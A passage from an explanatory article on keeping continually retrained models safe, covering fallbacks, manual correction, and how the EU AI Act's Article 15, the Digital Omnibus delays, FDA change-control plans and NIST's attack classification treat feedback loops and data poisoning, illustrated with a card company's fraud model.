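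A simpler fallback keeps some automatic decisions running. The card company could use its fixed rules to catch obvious fraud and add a spending limit for new accounts. Poisoned records cannot change these rules, but a thief can learn to stay below the limit. A simple method can also be more accurate than a complex frozen model. For one group of Melbourne buildings in lockdown, repeating last week's reading gave better predictions than the frozen network. The updated network was more accurate than both, so a fallback is most useful until the operator can trust an update.

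People can use information that the model lacks, such as the announcement of a lockdown. Experts corrected French electricity forecasts by hand in spring 2020. Manual correction is practical for a national forecast with a limited number of values each day, but investigators who can check 100 purchases cannot correct the scores of 100,000. The card company could stop updates, apply a temporary rule to bulk orders and have investigators check a random sample. Their findings would provide fresh labels for the next acceptance test.

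### Official rules and guidance

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). The Act calls this a feedback loop. A fraud model can create one if investigators label mainly the purchases it flags, because the next version then learns little about the fraud it missed.

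Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust. It does not prescribe a holding period, a particular filter or an acceptance test, so companies have to choose controls that suit their risks.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated July 8, 2026, delays them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. Annex III's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover the card company's model.

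Systems already in use before the relevant date generally have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design does not change. The amended provision does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to seek advance approval for future model changes. They submit a predetermined change control plan, as set out in guidance finalised in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This suits regular retraining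 with a fixed acceptance test, but an emergency update after an unforeseen shock may fall outside the plan and need a separate review.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a classification of attacks on machine learning in 2025 as voluntary guidance. *WAPP* draws on this classification to describe attackers by their goals, capabilities, knowledge and ability to adapt. NIST separates the indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks described earlier, and an operator can use these categories to check which attacks an acceptance test covers.
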